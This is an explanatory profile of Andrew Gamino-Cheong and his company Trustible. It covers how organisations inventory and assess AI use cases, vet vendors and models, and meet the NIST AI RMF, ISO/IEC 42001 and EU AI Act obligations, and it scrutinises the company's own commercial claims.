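# Andrew Gamino-Cheong on AI governance in practice and compliance with the EU AI Act

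## Andrew Gamino-Cheong, Trustible and the rules they work with

Andrew Gamino-Cheong is a machine-learning engineer and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Trustible, a software company in Arlington, Virginia. Trustible sells tools for AI governance, meaning the policies, roles, reviews and records an organisation relies on to decide how it may use AI and to check that use. A hospital or an insurer that wants to use AI has laws to obey, standards it may choose to follow, and often only a few people to review many proposals. Gamino-Cheong writes and speaks about how those people can make applying the rules routine, including which uses of AI to record, which risks to look for, what to ask a vendor, and what to change when a new law arrives.

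### From policy data to AI governance

Gamino-Cheong graduated from Georgetown University in 2015 with a degree in computer science and government, and he has a master's in computer science from the University of Maryland. At Georgetown he researched privacy exposure with Lisa Singh, who now directs the university's Massive Data Institute. He said in the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Massive Data Institute welcomes first cohort of non-resident affiliates* that this research shaped much of his later thinking about the risks of AI.

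He then spent seven and a half years at FiscalNote, a company that sells information about legislation and policy. According to his biography in the Massive Data Institute's *MDI Non-Resident Affiliates*, he worked there as a software engineer, a tech lead and an engineering director. He helped build systems that pull in data from outside sources, the search infrastructure on top of them, and a machine-learning platform that teams could share. Qwoted's *Andrew Gamino-Cheong*, a profile for journalists looking for experts, adds that he developed and deployed AI systems to analyse how policy gets made. So he has first-hand experience of running AI in a business, and he has worked around legislation for most of his career. But he has done so as an engineer, and none of these biographies lists legal practice, auditing or a compliance post, which is a reason to check his readings of a statute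 against its text.

The safe founding date for Trustible is 2023, though its founders may well have started work in late 2022. The company came "out of stealth" on 19 April 2023, when Trustible (2023) announced $1.6 million of early investment and named its two founders, Gamino-Cheong and Gerald Kierce, both early FiscalNote employees. Built In's *Trustible*, an entry in a jobs directory, gives 2023 as the founding year. Two details suggest an earlier start: a company that already has investors and pilot customers in April has usually existed for a while, and seven and a half years from a 2015 graduation ends around the turn of 2023.

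He was still chief technology officer at Trustible, which he co-founded, on 22 July, according to a company press release (Trustible, 2026). His Georgetown affiliation may have ended. The Massive Data Institute started its non-resident programme in September 2024 and appoints affiliates for two years, so his term should have ended around the autumn of 2026 unless he re-applied, as the programme allows. According to the same 2024 biography, he has worked on standards at the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, and in the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations brought together by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

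### What Trustible sells

Trustible's software manages AI by use case. A use case is one particular purpose for which an organisation uses AI, as distinct from the model or product behind it. Kierce explained why in *Member Spotlight* (2026), an interview with both founders by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. He said that recording an internal call and recording a conversation between a patient and a doctor may look like nearly the same use of AI, but the risks are very different.

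A customer first builds an AI inventory, a maintained record of its use cases, models and vendors. An employee who wants to use AI for something new fills in an intake form. The software then suggests relevant risks and mitigations, which are measures that make a risk less likely or less harmful. It also gives the proposal a risk score, sends it to the people who must approve it, and keeps the paperwork for an auditor. Kierce calls it "TurboTax for AI governance", after the American program that leads people through a tax return one question at a time. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the product in a catalogue as *Trustible AI Governance Platform*, but states that it does not vet the tools it lists.

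Kierce says Trustible's main market is regulated industries such as healthcare, insurance and financial services. Trustible names the defence contractor Leidos, the insurer Guardian Life and the brewer Molson Coors among its customers. It also sells to government agencies through the reseller Carahsoft, under a deal reported in SalesTechStar's *Trustible and Carahsoft Announce Strategic Partnership to Bring AI Governance Platform*.

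Trustible is small, with 20 employees, eight of them in product and technology, according to Built In. In June 2025 it announced that it had raised $4.6 million in a seed round, the first substantial investment in a young company (Trustible, 2025). The venture firm Lookout Ventures led the round, and the office of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, took part. At that point, by Trustible's own count, 38% of its customers were Fortune 500 companies and 62% were publicly traded. Trustible planned to use the money to double its Arlington team, according to *Startup Trustible Raises $4.6 Million to Lead in AI Governance* (Bedford, 2025), an article for the county's economic development agency.

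Gamino-Cheong therefore has a direct commercial interest in demand for governance. Trustible earns more when more organisations think they need a governance programme, and the surest way to persuade them is a law. Trustible (2026) openly linked regulation to sales in a press release of 17 June: "Regulatory pressure is accelerating procurement." The release also included a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the market for AI governance software will grow from $65 million in 2024 to over $1.4 billion by 2030. Kierce counts more than 100 other vendors in that market.

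A seller of compliance software may make the rules sound more urgent, or harder to follow by hand, than they are. It may matter more that a vendor that measures itself by approvals has little reason to dwell on cases where a review should reject a proposal. Trustible's pitch is that governance speeds up the adoption of AI, and its headline results are that customers approve four times as many use cases, get through intake ten times faster and cut the length of the review cycle by 60%. The company publishes these figures without a baseline or a number of customers, and none of them counts harms avoided or proposals that a review rightly stopped.

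Trustible is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. This reduces Gamino-Cheong's commercial interest somewhat but doesn't remove it. His advice may still be sound, because someone who has watched many companies work through their intake queues knows things that a reader of statutes does not. The interest is a much stronger reason for caution about his claims on urgency and what software can achieve than about claims anyone can check against the text of a law.

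### Whose view is it?

Much of what circulates as Gamino-Cheong's thinking is company writing. The largest body of it is *The Trustible AI Newsletter*, which began in January 2024 as a fortnightly mix of policy news, governance advice and product updates. In the first issue, Trustible covered a US ruling that let Apple and Disney shareholders vote on the companies' use of AI, a NIST report on attacks against AI systems and a list of questions to put to AI vendors, and signed off as "The Trustible Team". Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists 40 issues, the latest from mid-2025. It names Gamino-Cheong as an author together with Tanner Bokor, who was then Trustible's marketing director, John Hopkins-Gillispie and the company itself. In the newsletter's own archive, though, all twelve issues from January to June 2025 carry only the byline Trustible.

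An unsigned issue is therefore evidence of what Trustible thinks but not proof that Gamino-Cheong agrees, even though he may have drafted it and, as a founder, presumably did not object to it. The same is true of the unsigned parts of the company's press releases and of its research, such as its Model Transparency Ratings, which score how much AI developers disclose about their models.

Interviews, signed articles and quotations under his name are better evidence of his own position. He gave AI Quick Bits a podcast interview, *Interview with Andrew Gamino-Cheong, CTO of Trustible* (2023), a few months after the launch, and he occasionally comments in the press. On Qwoted, for instance, he advises human-resources departments never to leave decisions on dismissal or discipline to AI. The Georgetown affiliates also contributed to a Massive Data Institute brief on privacy and generative AI.

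The CHAI interview is especially useful because it prints the founders' answers separately. In it, Kierce says that risk often depends more on the use case than on the model, which is close to being Trustible's founding idea. Gamino-Cheong's most distinctive answer is that governance teams usually have privacy and security protections in place already but do not recognise them as mitigations, so they worry about twenty risks when only two or three still need work.

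Quotations in press releases need more caution than interview answers, because companies edit them. In June 2026 Trustible announced an honourable mention in Gartner's first market comparison of AI governance platforms, and quoted Kierce as saying that the mention "validates" what customers already knew. When the company reissued the announcement in July, "validates" had become "reflects" and the quotation included the qualifier "In our view". Gamino-Cheong's quotation was identical both times. He said, "The governance challenge isn't about monitoring models in production," and that the real challenge is how organisations decide which AI to deploy, on what conditions and with what oversight. Yet in March he had told CHAI that governance requires ongoing monitoring and feedback, and that organisations need to reassess models they deployed a year ago. The two statements are consistent if he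 means that the decision comes first and monitoring supports it. The interview gives the fuller account of his view, and the press release is closer to a sales line against competitors who sell monitoring tools.

Gamino-Cheong said Trustible's lists of risks and mitigations "already draw heavily" on the AI Incident Database when Trustible (2026) announced in January that it would lead the database's first group of corporate sponsors. The database is a public collection of more than 5,000 reports of events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and an independent non-profit runs it. Trustible now helps to pay for a source it relies on. Gamino-Cheong said the company would support the non-profit's independence and not shape it, and Trustible has promised to stay out of decisions about which incidents to log and how to evaluate them.

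### Two voluntary instruments and one law

Three documents come up often in this work: a framework from NIST, an international standard and the EU AI Act. Trustible named the NIST framework and the Act, then still a draft, in its 2023 launch announcement, and its first newsletter offered a cheat sheet comparing all three. Because they are different kinds of document, the consequences for an organisation that ignores one depend on which it ignores.

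NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, the NIST AI RMF, in January 2023. It is voluntary. NIST does not enforce it and issues no certificate for following it, so an organisation that says it follows the framework is making a claim about itself. The framework sorts the work into four functions:

- Govern: set the policies, decide who is responsible for what, and build the habits that the rest depends on.
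- Map: establish the context, including what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure: analyse and track the risks, by testing where tests exist and by judgement where they don't.
- Manage: rank the risks, act on the ones that matter most, and respond when something fails.

For example, a hospital might want software that records consultations and drafts the notes. Under Govern, it names the person who can approve or stop the tool. Under Map, it writes down that patients are affected and that a mistake could end up in a medical record. Under Measure, it might compare a sample of drafts with the recordings and count the invented symptoms. Under Manage, it has to act on what it found, perhaps by requiring a doctor to sign every note or by dropping the tool. NIST intends Govern to run through the other three functions, and organisations to return to the functions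 as the system or its use changes rather than complete them once in sequence.

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is also voluntary. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives, responsibilities and processes through which an organisation directs its work with AI. It also requires internal audits and continual improvement. An independent certification body audits the organisation and, if it passes, issues a certificate. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, within a stated scope. A certified company can still deploy an inaccurate model, and the certificate does not by itself show compliance with any law. Customers may require certification in a contract, which makes meeting the standard an obligation to them.

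The EU AI Act is binding and entered into force in August 2024. Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that it builds on Europe's product safety regime. The Act treats an AI system rather like a machine or a toy, which must meet requirements before it goes on sale. It also applies to companies outside Europe if they sell AI systems there or if people in the EU use the output, which is why a firm in Virginia has customers asking about it.

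The Act's requirements depend on the threat a system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The Act bans some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers and that needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and some uses of biometrics. Some lower-risk systems have only a duty of transparency. For example, a chatbot's users must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine. Most other AI has few or no specific duties under the Act.

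It is hard to tell exactly which systems count as high-risk. A system on the Act's list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people. The European Commission still had only draft guidelines on such questions in June 2026, when Cooper, Hansen and colleagues (2026) summarised them for clients in *EU AI Act Update*. By then the EU was postponing the high-risk duties through a 2026 amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

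An organisation's duties also depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. Most of Trustible's customers would be deployers of the tools they buy and providers of anything they build and sell, so one company can hold both roles and has to work out its role for each system.

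General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own systems, have separate rules. The law firm Bird & Bird's guide, *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), covers these rules in their own chapter, including the further duties for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The rules apply to the model's provider and do not replace the rules for systems. Suppose a bank buys software that ranks job applicants, and the software company built it on a large language model from a third firm. The third firm is the provider of a GPAI model. The software company is the provider of a recruitment system, which is high-risk because ranking applicants counts as profiling. The bank is the system's deployer. It has its own duties and depends on the other two companies for most of what it needs to know about how the ranking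 works.

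## Recording an organisation's uses of AI and assessing their risks

The bank with the applicant-ranking software can work out its duties only if somebody there knows what the software is used for. Gamino-Cheong and Trustible therefore start with a record of AI uses and base the rest of the work on it. An employee proposes a use case, the organisation enters it in its AI inventory and identifies the risks, and reviewers compare those risks with existing protections. Somebody then approves or refuses the proposal. If it is approved, the organisation monitors the use case and reassesses it when the model or the use changes.

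Some of these steps come from Gamino-Cheong himself, mostly in the March 2026 CHAI interview, while others appear only in Trustible's company material. All of them have some counterpart in the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001.

### Where the steps sit in the standards

NIST publishes a crosswalk, a table that pairs each item of its framework with clauses of the ISO standard. In item 1.6 of the Govern function, NIST calls for mechanisms to inventory AI systems, resourced according to the organisation's risk priorities. Most of the risk assessment belongs to the Map function, which has five groups of items. Map 1 covers the purpose and setting of a system, Map 2 its tasks and the limits of its knowledge, and Map 3 its benefits, costs, scope and human oversight. Map 4 covers risks and controls for components, including those from outside suppliers. Under Map 5, the organisation estimates how likely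 and how large each impact is.

| Step | Who recommends it | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001, in NIST's pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Trustible | Map 1.1 | 6.1.4 and B.5.2, impact assessment |
| Inventory entry | Gamino-Cheong and Trustible | Govern 1.6 | B.4.2 to B.4.6, resources |
| Identification of risks | Gamino-Cheong and Trustible | Map 3.2 and 5.1 | 6.1.2, risk assessment |
| Match with existing protections | Gamino-Cheong | Map 4.2 | B.6.2.7, B.8.2 and B.10.3, documentation and suppliers |
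| Approval | Trustible | Manage 1.1 | B.9.2 to B.9.4, responsible and intended use |
| Monitoring | Gamino-Cheong | Manage 4.1 | B.6.2.6, operation and monitoring |
| Reassessment | Gamino-Cheong | Govern 1.5 and Manage 4.1 | 8.2 and 8.4, risk and impact assessment |

NIST based the crosswalk on the final draft of the ISO standard, and the crosswalk contains slips. For example, it labels clause B.2.2 "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another. A pairing shows only that two provisions deal with related subjects, so an organisation that has done what NIST describes may still fail an audit against the paired clause.

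The inventories also differ in what they list. NIST's lists AI systems, Trustible's lists use cases, and the paired ISO clauses cover the resources behind a system, such as data, tools, computing power and people. A hospital could satisfy the wording of Govern 1.6 with one line for a transcription tool that its staff use in ten ways, and would address the ten purposes only under Map 1.1. Trustible records systems and their purposes together, since its inventory also covers models and vendors. This is probably better for general-purpose tools, though it makes the list much longer.

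### One hospital, two uses of the same tool

Suppose a hospital uses a transcription tool for internal calls, and one of its clinics now wants to use it to record consultations and draft the medical notes. Kierce draws the contrast between the two kinds of recording, but the hospital and its figures are illustrative.

The clinic manager begins with an intake form, whose length is hard to get right. Gamino-Cheong discussed intake in September 2025 on a Trustible-sponsored panel at a conference of the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance. According to the session description, IAPP's *What is the "Perfect" AI Use Case Intake Process?* (2025), too many questions produce poor answers or discourage teams from starting, while too few leave reviewers without the context they need. The description proposes "tiered" intake, which quickly identifies the proposals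 that need more scrutiny. Although the description is not in his words, it fits the view Qwoted attributes to him, that organisations should adopt low-risk uses quickly and assess high-risk ones.

The hospital might start its form by asking whether the tool records patients, whether its output goes into a medical record, and whether an error could change someone's treatment. For internal calls, all three answers would be no and the use would be approved in a day, while for consultations all three would be yes and the use would get a full review.

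The hospital then opens a new inventory entry, even though it already has the product. The entry records the purpose, the clinic manager as owner, the people affected, the data, the vendor, the model version and a review date. It links to the same vendor and model as the entry for internal calls, so that when the vendor replaces the model, the hospital can find both uses.

The next step is to assess the risks. The hospital's two entries partly support what Kierce told CHAI, that the use case often matters more than the model. The tool may get the same proportion of words wrong in both settings, but an error in a drug dose can injure someone, while one in the minutes of a staffing call is a nuisance.

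The model still affects how often errors happen. Trustible's unsigned newsletter *Understanding the Risks of AI Hallucinations in Medicine* (March 2025) listed causes of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Those in the models themselves included thin medical training data, overconfidence and weak diagnostic reasoning. Models have improved since, but the problem remains. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) described a Yale study in which first-year medical students revised their own notes using AI drafts. The students' notes generally held up, but the drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. An omission is probably harder for a doctor to catch than an invented detail, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

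When a review turns up many risks, Gamino-Cheong advises taking existing protections into account. In his example, this reduces twenty perceived risks to two or three. He told CHAI that overlooking these protections lengthens intake, and that teams that have mapped them once can repeat the pattern for other use cases. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* similarly encourages teams to use existing governance structures and expertise.

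At the hospital, encryption, staff logins, the vendor contract and the rules on deleting recordings seem to deal with seventeen of the twenty risks. The other three are errors in the notes, patients' consent, and doctors who sign the notes without reading them. But the hospital designed those protections for internal calls. When it checks them, it finds that the deletion rule doesn't cover audio from consultations, that all the administrative staff can open the transcripts, and that the vendor contract excludes patient data. Six risks now need work, twice as many as the mapping suggested. Gamino-Cheong gave his figures as an example of what customers often find. He cited no sample and didn't indicate how many of the protections anyone had tested. NIST covers this check in Measure 1.2, under which organisations regularly assess whether their existing controls are effective.

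A committee then makes the decision. Kierce says many organisations set up committees with members from several teams, which helps because knowledge of AI is uneven and the members come to share an understanding of it. Trustible's *AI models, committees, reliance, and safety*, an unsigned newsletter of February 2025, discusses the difficulties more frankly. They are building accountability, winning support for the committee's work and keeping every member equally informed. The newsletter then offers a white paper that includes Trustible's own platform among the remedies. NIST addresses accountability more directly in Govern 2.3, under which executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. So the hospital might seat a doctor, a nurse, a privacy officer and a security engineer on the committee, and make the medical director answerable for the committee's decisions.

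The committee also needs a standard to decide by. Kierce concedes that the science on how much hallucination is acceptable in medicine is still developing. He argues that organisations should weigh the benefits as carefully as the risks, since AI may sometimes be less risky than the human alternative. The hospital can test this for its own case by recording 200 pilot consultations, having doctors correct the AI drafts, and counting the serious errors that remain. It then records 200 consultations where doctors write the notes unaided and counts the serious errors in those notes. If the corrected drafts are worse, the committee should refuse. NIST allows for refusal. Under Manage 1.1 an organisation determines whether deployment should proceed at all, and under Manage 2.1 it considers alternatives that don't use AI.

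If the tool passes, the clinic checks a sample of notes every month and gives doctors an easy way to report errors. Gamino-Cheong told CHAI that many organisations have built intake processes, but that governance also has to cover a system's full life. He said an organisation might replace or reassess a year-old model partly to support agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Developers often disclose little about what changed between versions, so he concludes that organisations need to run their own assessments. The hospital could keep the pilot recordings, with the patients' consent, and run them through each new version.

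Somebody has to notice when a reassessment is due. Trustible calls the events that should prompt one "governance triggers", and in its March 2025 newsletter it gave the examples of a new model version and a customer's report of a possible incident. In a white paper, the company sorted triggers by how often they are likely to occur, which group is likely to set them off and how much they are likely to affect the application. It left for later which action should follow each trigger, and an organisation can do little with the list until it has decided that. The hospital could decide to rerun the test recordings when there is a new model version and to investigate a patient's complaint within a week. A request to have the tool suggest diagnoses would require a new intake form, because that is a different use.

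By March 2026, Trustible had sponsored a panel devoted to this later work, again with Gamino-Cheong. IAPP's description, *AI Governance Year 2* (2026), lists periodic review, substantial modification and monitoring as open questions for the panel.

### What risk lists and incident records add

To identify twenty risks, the hospital's reviewers can start from a risk taxonomy, an organised list of categories, and from records of AI incidents. In Map 5.1, NIST includes public incident reports among the grounds for estimating an impact. Gamino-Cheong has said that Trustible's own taxonomies draw on the AI Incident Database. In January 2026, Trustible promised customers alerts about new incidents that concern a use case, model or vendor in their inventory.

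A useful alert depends on matching the incident to the right entry. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) write in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* that product names are a poor guide to these matches. A popular model collects incidents from many unrelated applications, and the most relevant incident may involve a different model. Trustible matches by intended use instead. For each incident, a language model writes the statement of purpose that someone might have written for the system before deployment. It also reduces each inventory entry to the same kind of statement. The software then turns the statements into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings, and looks for close pairs. An error by one company's note-taking tool can therefore appear beside the hospital's entry for a rival product.

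The authors are insiders. Kornilova is Trustible's director of machine learning, McGregor founded the database and Atherton is its lead editor. They give no figure for how often the matches are right. They acknowledge that the language model may misdescribe a purpose, and that the database leans towards events that attracted media or academic attention, so the lack of a match is no evidence of safety. The matches also depend on how the inventory entry is worded. If the hospital had written only "call recording", it would probably get alerts about call centres.

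Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found inconsistencies in what the databases collect. The AI Incident Database includes near harms, while the OECD's definition covers only harm that has happened, so the hospital can't simply compare counts from the two. Some taxonomies sort incidents by cause and others by the harm done. Sidhu and colleagues think it may be useful to have both, but nobody has applied any single taxonomy to the whole AI Incident Database, so a low count in one category may just reflect incomplete labelling. The US government had no central database of AI incidents in December 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported calls for one.

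AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses. If an AI tool invents an allergy in a patient's note and the doctor catches it before signing, only the hospital can log the error, and a run of such cases may be its best warning. Sidhu and colleagues also cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That is a good reason to make reporting easy for doctors and patients.

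There is even less evidence on which mitigations work. For *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) started from 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, found responses to the incident in 6,893 of them and sorted these responses into 32 types. Nine of the types were additions to an MIT taxonomy based on 13 published frameworks. They report that the taxonomy expanded by 67%, but the number of types grew by only 39%. The 67% figure compares the 9,629 labels that used the new types with the 14,365 that used the old ones.

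Despite its title, the study doesn't measure whether any response worked. It counts "avoidance and denial", where a company rejects responsibility, as a category of mitigation, although denial doesn't make anyone safer. The category it adds for withdrawing a system or restricting its use is more useful. NIST's Manage 2.4 also covers deactivating systems. Before launch, the hospital should decide who can switch the tool off and how the clinic will take notes on a day when that happens.

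### Where the procedure breaks down

An inventory that relies on intake forms contains only what people choose to report. The security company Delinea found that 59% of organisations discover unapproved AI tools at least monthly, according to EM360Tech, although the breakdown in its chart adds up to 56%. A doctor who dictates notes into an app on her own phone won't appear in the hospital's record. The hospital would have to check expense claims and network traffic, or ask staff, to find out. A slow or tedious intake process makes this worse, because people may avoid the form and still use the tool.

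The consultation tool relies mainly on the doctor who signs the note, a protection that is easy to overrate. Kierce points out that early adopters, such as a hospital's AI innovation team, usually know how to supervise an AI system, but other users may not. Those users need training to recognise risks and to know when to override the output. Gamino-Cheong similarly says that people have to learn to recognise the different types of hallucination.

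Trustible's February 2025 newsletter discussed over-reliance, the habit of accepting AI output uncritically. It drew on a Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University survey of 319 professionals, many of whom described moving from doing a task to supervising it. Trustible suggested that AI may dull people's thinking, but the survey can't establish this because it relies on participants' accounts of their own thinking. Even so, Trustible sensibly recommends educating users, designing interfaces that interrupt them at the right moment, and requiring checks that don't depend on anyone's alertness. It also warned that people who learn more about AI's limits may become less willing to use it. The hospital could measure over-reliance directly by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many its doctors catch.

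Entries also go out of date. The clinic manager leaves, the vendor swaps the model and three more clinics start using the tool, but the inventory still lists one clinic, the old version and the former manager as owner. Alerts about new incidents then reach nobody. Trustible's inventory takes in metadata and tracks usage automatically, according to the reseller Carahsoft's page *How Trustible Helps Agencies Get AI Governance Done, Starting Day One*. That might catch a new version, but it is unlikely to reveal that doctors have begun to treat the draft as a second opinion.

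### Does governance speed adoption?

Kierce told CHAI that organisations with structured governance often "dramatically increase" the number of use cases they can deploy. Gamino-Cheong makes the narrower claim that mapping existing protections shortens intake. His claim is easier to believe because he identifies a particular delay and a way to remove it.

Trustible's evidence for the broader claim is weak. In June 2025 it announced that a Fortune 500 consumer-goods company had doubled the number of its AI use cases since adopting the software. But AI use was rising anyway. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that adoption among these large US companies has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022. A company that starts an inventory will also discover uses it already had, so the count can rise without any new deployment.

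The most concrete result comes from the defence contractor Leidos, where a proof of concept reportedly cut initial intake from weeks to hours, and in select cases to minutes (Leidos and Trustible, 2026). Leidos is Trustible's partner as well as its customer, and the companies did not give the number of cases. They also stated that the reviews stayed rigorous but offered no measure of this, so the reviews could be faster because they are less thorough rather than because they waste less time.

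Surveys find that organisations with more developed AI governance also tend to use more AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 300 IT and security professionals in a study commissioned by Google Cloud. Among organisations with comprehensive AI policies, 46% reported early use of agents, compared with 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still writing their policies, according to SecurityBrief UK. The alliance called governance a "maturity multiplier", as Security Boulevard's *CSA Study* (2025) reported. But only 26% of organisations had comprehensive policies, so the 46% is roughly 36 respondents. Adoption may also lead to governance, since a company that is about to deploy agents has a reason to finish its policy. The data company Databricks reports a larger difference, cited in a blog post by Dataiku, another software vendor. It says companies that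 use governance tools put 12 times as many AI projects into production. Here too, adoption may come first, because companies with many projects are the most likely to buy such tools.

Other surveys suggest the opposite. Zapier's *The Ultimate Enterprise AI Governance Report*, based on a survey of 200 technical leaders and practitioners at large companies, identifies governance as the biggest barrier to organisation-wide AI transformation and attributes this to manual reviews and central approval boards. Zapier sells automation, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. In a 2025 survey by Gradient Flow, 45% of respondents named pressure to ship quickly as the main barrier to governance, which suggests that many teams find speed and governance in conflict.

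The academic literature is consistent with governance either speeding up or slowing down AI adoption. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) lists factors that earlier researchers have linked to adoption, and one study it covers includes both mature data governance and bureaucracy with centralised decisions. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* cites work by Makridis, who found that adoption correlated most strongly with how clear an organisation's AI strategy seemed to be. Governance may well speed up adoption where it replaces a slow or unclear process, because employees learn what they may do and whom to ask. A review will add time where there was none before, and it should for the consultation tool. A hospital group could test these effects by introducing the procedure in some clinics before others, then comparing how long proposals take, how many the committees refuse and how many serious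 errors follow.

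## Checking a vendor and its AI model

A hospital can learn how often a transcription tool makes serious errors by piloting it in 200 consultations. But it has to ask the vendor what data the developer trained the model on, how quickly the vendor fixes faults, and who else can access the recordings. Gamino-Cheong explains what to ask in *Choosing the Best AI Tools*. The article, last updated in October 2024, appears under his byline on a website that lists AI tools.

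### The questions he would ask

Vendors generally publish their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Gamino-Cheong calls choosing software by these scores "scoreboarding". He objects that buyers can't tell from the scores what a model's main limitations are, what legal and ethical risks arise from how its developer collected the data, or how likely its performance is to drift over time. A high score on medical exam questions is a poor guide to whether an AI tool will pick up a drug dose spoken while a child is crying.

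He recommends a due diligence review instead, ideally by a team that knows AI, cybersecurity, law and the field where the tool will be used. The team first looks at the vendor's maturity. A mature vendor regularly reviews its models' performance, sets clear metrics for it, and signs a service level agreement, a contract that can commit it to handling incident reports within a fixed time, for example.

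The buyer asks for a datasheet on the training data. It should explain how the developer collected and cleaned the data, summarise its contents, including any demographic breakdown, and assess its quality. Gamino-Cheong warns that a larger dataset isn't necessarily safer, because developers seeking volume have taken on copyright and privacy problems. He would rather know whether the data represents the people the tool will serve. The hospital might check whether the data includes its patients' accents, and speech from real consultations as well as clean studio recordings.

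The buyer checks the model itself by asking for a model card. NVIDIA traces the format to a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others, who wanted developers to state who built a model, what it is for and which uses are out of scope. Gamino-Cheong expects a card to describe the model's architecture and training, and to cover its testing in some depth. He thinks the best cards also state the model's risks, the mitigations in place and who is responsible for managing the risks that remain once other companies deploy it.

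The last part of the review covers the software around the model. Gamino-Cheong asks what security protections it has, how the vendor monitors performance, how users report a malfunction, and whether the tool can fetch data from other systems or act in them. A tool that only drafts notes is less of a concern than one that can also order drugs.

He is wary of vendors that have no clear AI policy, have little AI expertise or give evasive answers about development. He accepts that vendors may keep their architecture secret, but he calls a refusal to share benchmark or other test results "a massive red flag". This is consistent with his criticism of scoreboarding, because good scores aren't enough to judge a model by, but a vendor that withholds its results probably found them disappointing.

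The review relies heavily on documents that the seller writes. *AI Guidance procure with purpose*, from New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, acknowledges that vendors rarely give access to a model's internal workings. It instead advises agencies to ask for evidence of real deployments in similar settings and to focus on what the system produces in practice. The article doesn't mention a trial or a call to another customer, and a hospital should add both.

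The vendor often doesn't own the model, a problem he touches on only briefly. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Key Considerations for Multi-Vendor AI Solutions* (2026) points out that customers are used to one accountable supplier, but the main contractor for an AI product frequently depends on other companies' models and data that it doesn't fully control. The transcription vendor may therefore have no datasheet for the language model inside its tool. A buyer who treats every gap as evasion will reject some decent vendors, so it helps to know what the vendor could have obtained.

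### What model developers must disclose

In the EU, the AI Act now sets a minimum. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 53* gives providers of general-purpose AI models four main duties, which differ in who can see the results.

| Duty | Who sees the result | Does the open-source exemption cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI), including architecture, training, testing, data and energy use | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes |
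| Information for integrators (Annex XII), including intended tasks, technical specifications and the origin of the data | Companies that build the model into their own AI systems | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Article 53 names no recipient | No |
| A summary of the content used for training, on an official template | The public | No |

Article 53 does not entitle a hospital that only uses the tool to the first two sets of documents. The hospital can read the public summary and ask the vendor to answer questions from the integrators' information, which the vendor is entitled to receive. The vendor may not be free to share all of that information, because the Act protects trade secrets.

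The open-source exemption applies only if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and publishes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the architecture and information on usage. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the developer must not monetise the model. The exemption does not require the developer to release the training data.

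Models with systemic risk don't qualify. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 also requires providers of these models to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure and run evaluations, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

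### Trustible's ratings of 2024

Trustible tried to measure this kind of disclosure before the duties applied. It announced its Model Transparency Ratings on 23 April 2024 (Trustible, 2024). The company's announcement quotes Kierce, not Gamino-Cheong. Kierce described the ratings as a lens through which leaders could view potential risks.

The company's AI and policy staff rated 21 families of large language models, treating variants with the same documentation as one family. They read only what the developers had published themselves, on their websites, in press releases and technical papers, and on the code and model platforms GitHub and Hugging Face. The ratings are based on those documents as they stood between late February and mid-March 2024.

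Trustible drew 30 criteria from Articles 53 and 55 and Annexes XI and XII of the EU AI Act. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the developer had posted an acceptable use policy. Others were rated Unknown, Low, Medium or High. Medium generally meant that a deployer would have enough information to judge whether the model suited a task, and High meant that disclosure went beyond both the Act and established good practice. Staff also noted the source and a short justification for each criterion. The overall rating depended on how many criteria received a Yes or at least a Medium.

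An invented model, scored on six criteria of this kind, shows how the count works.

| Criterion | What the developer published | Label | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | The full policy | Yes | Yes |
| Size and architecture | Parameter count and a general description | Medium | Yes |
| Computing power for training | Nothing | Unknown | No |
| Training data sources | "Public and licensed data" | Low | No |
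| Data preparation | One sentence on filtering | Low | No |
| Testing | Results, methods and code | High | Yes |

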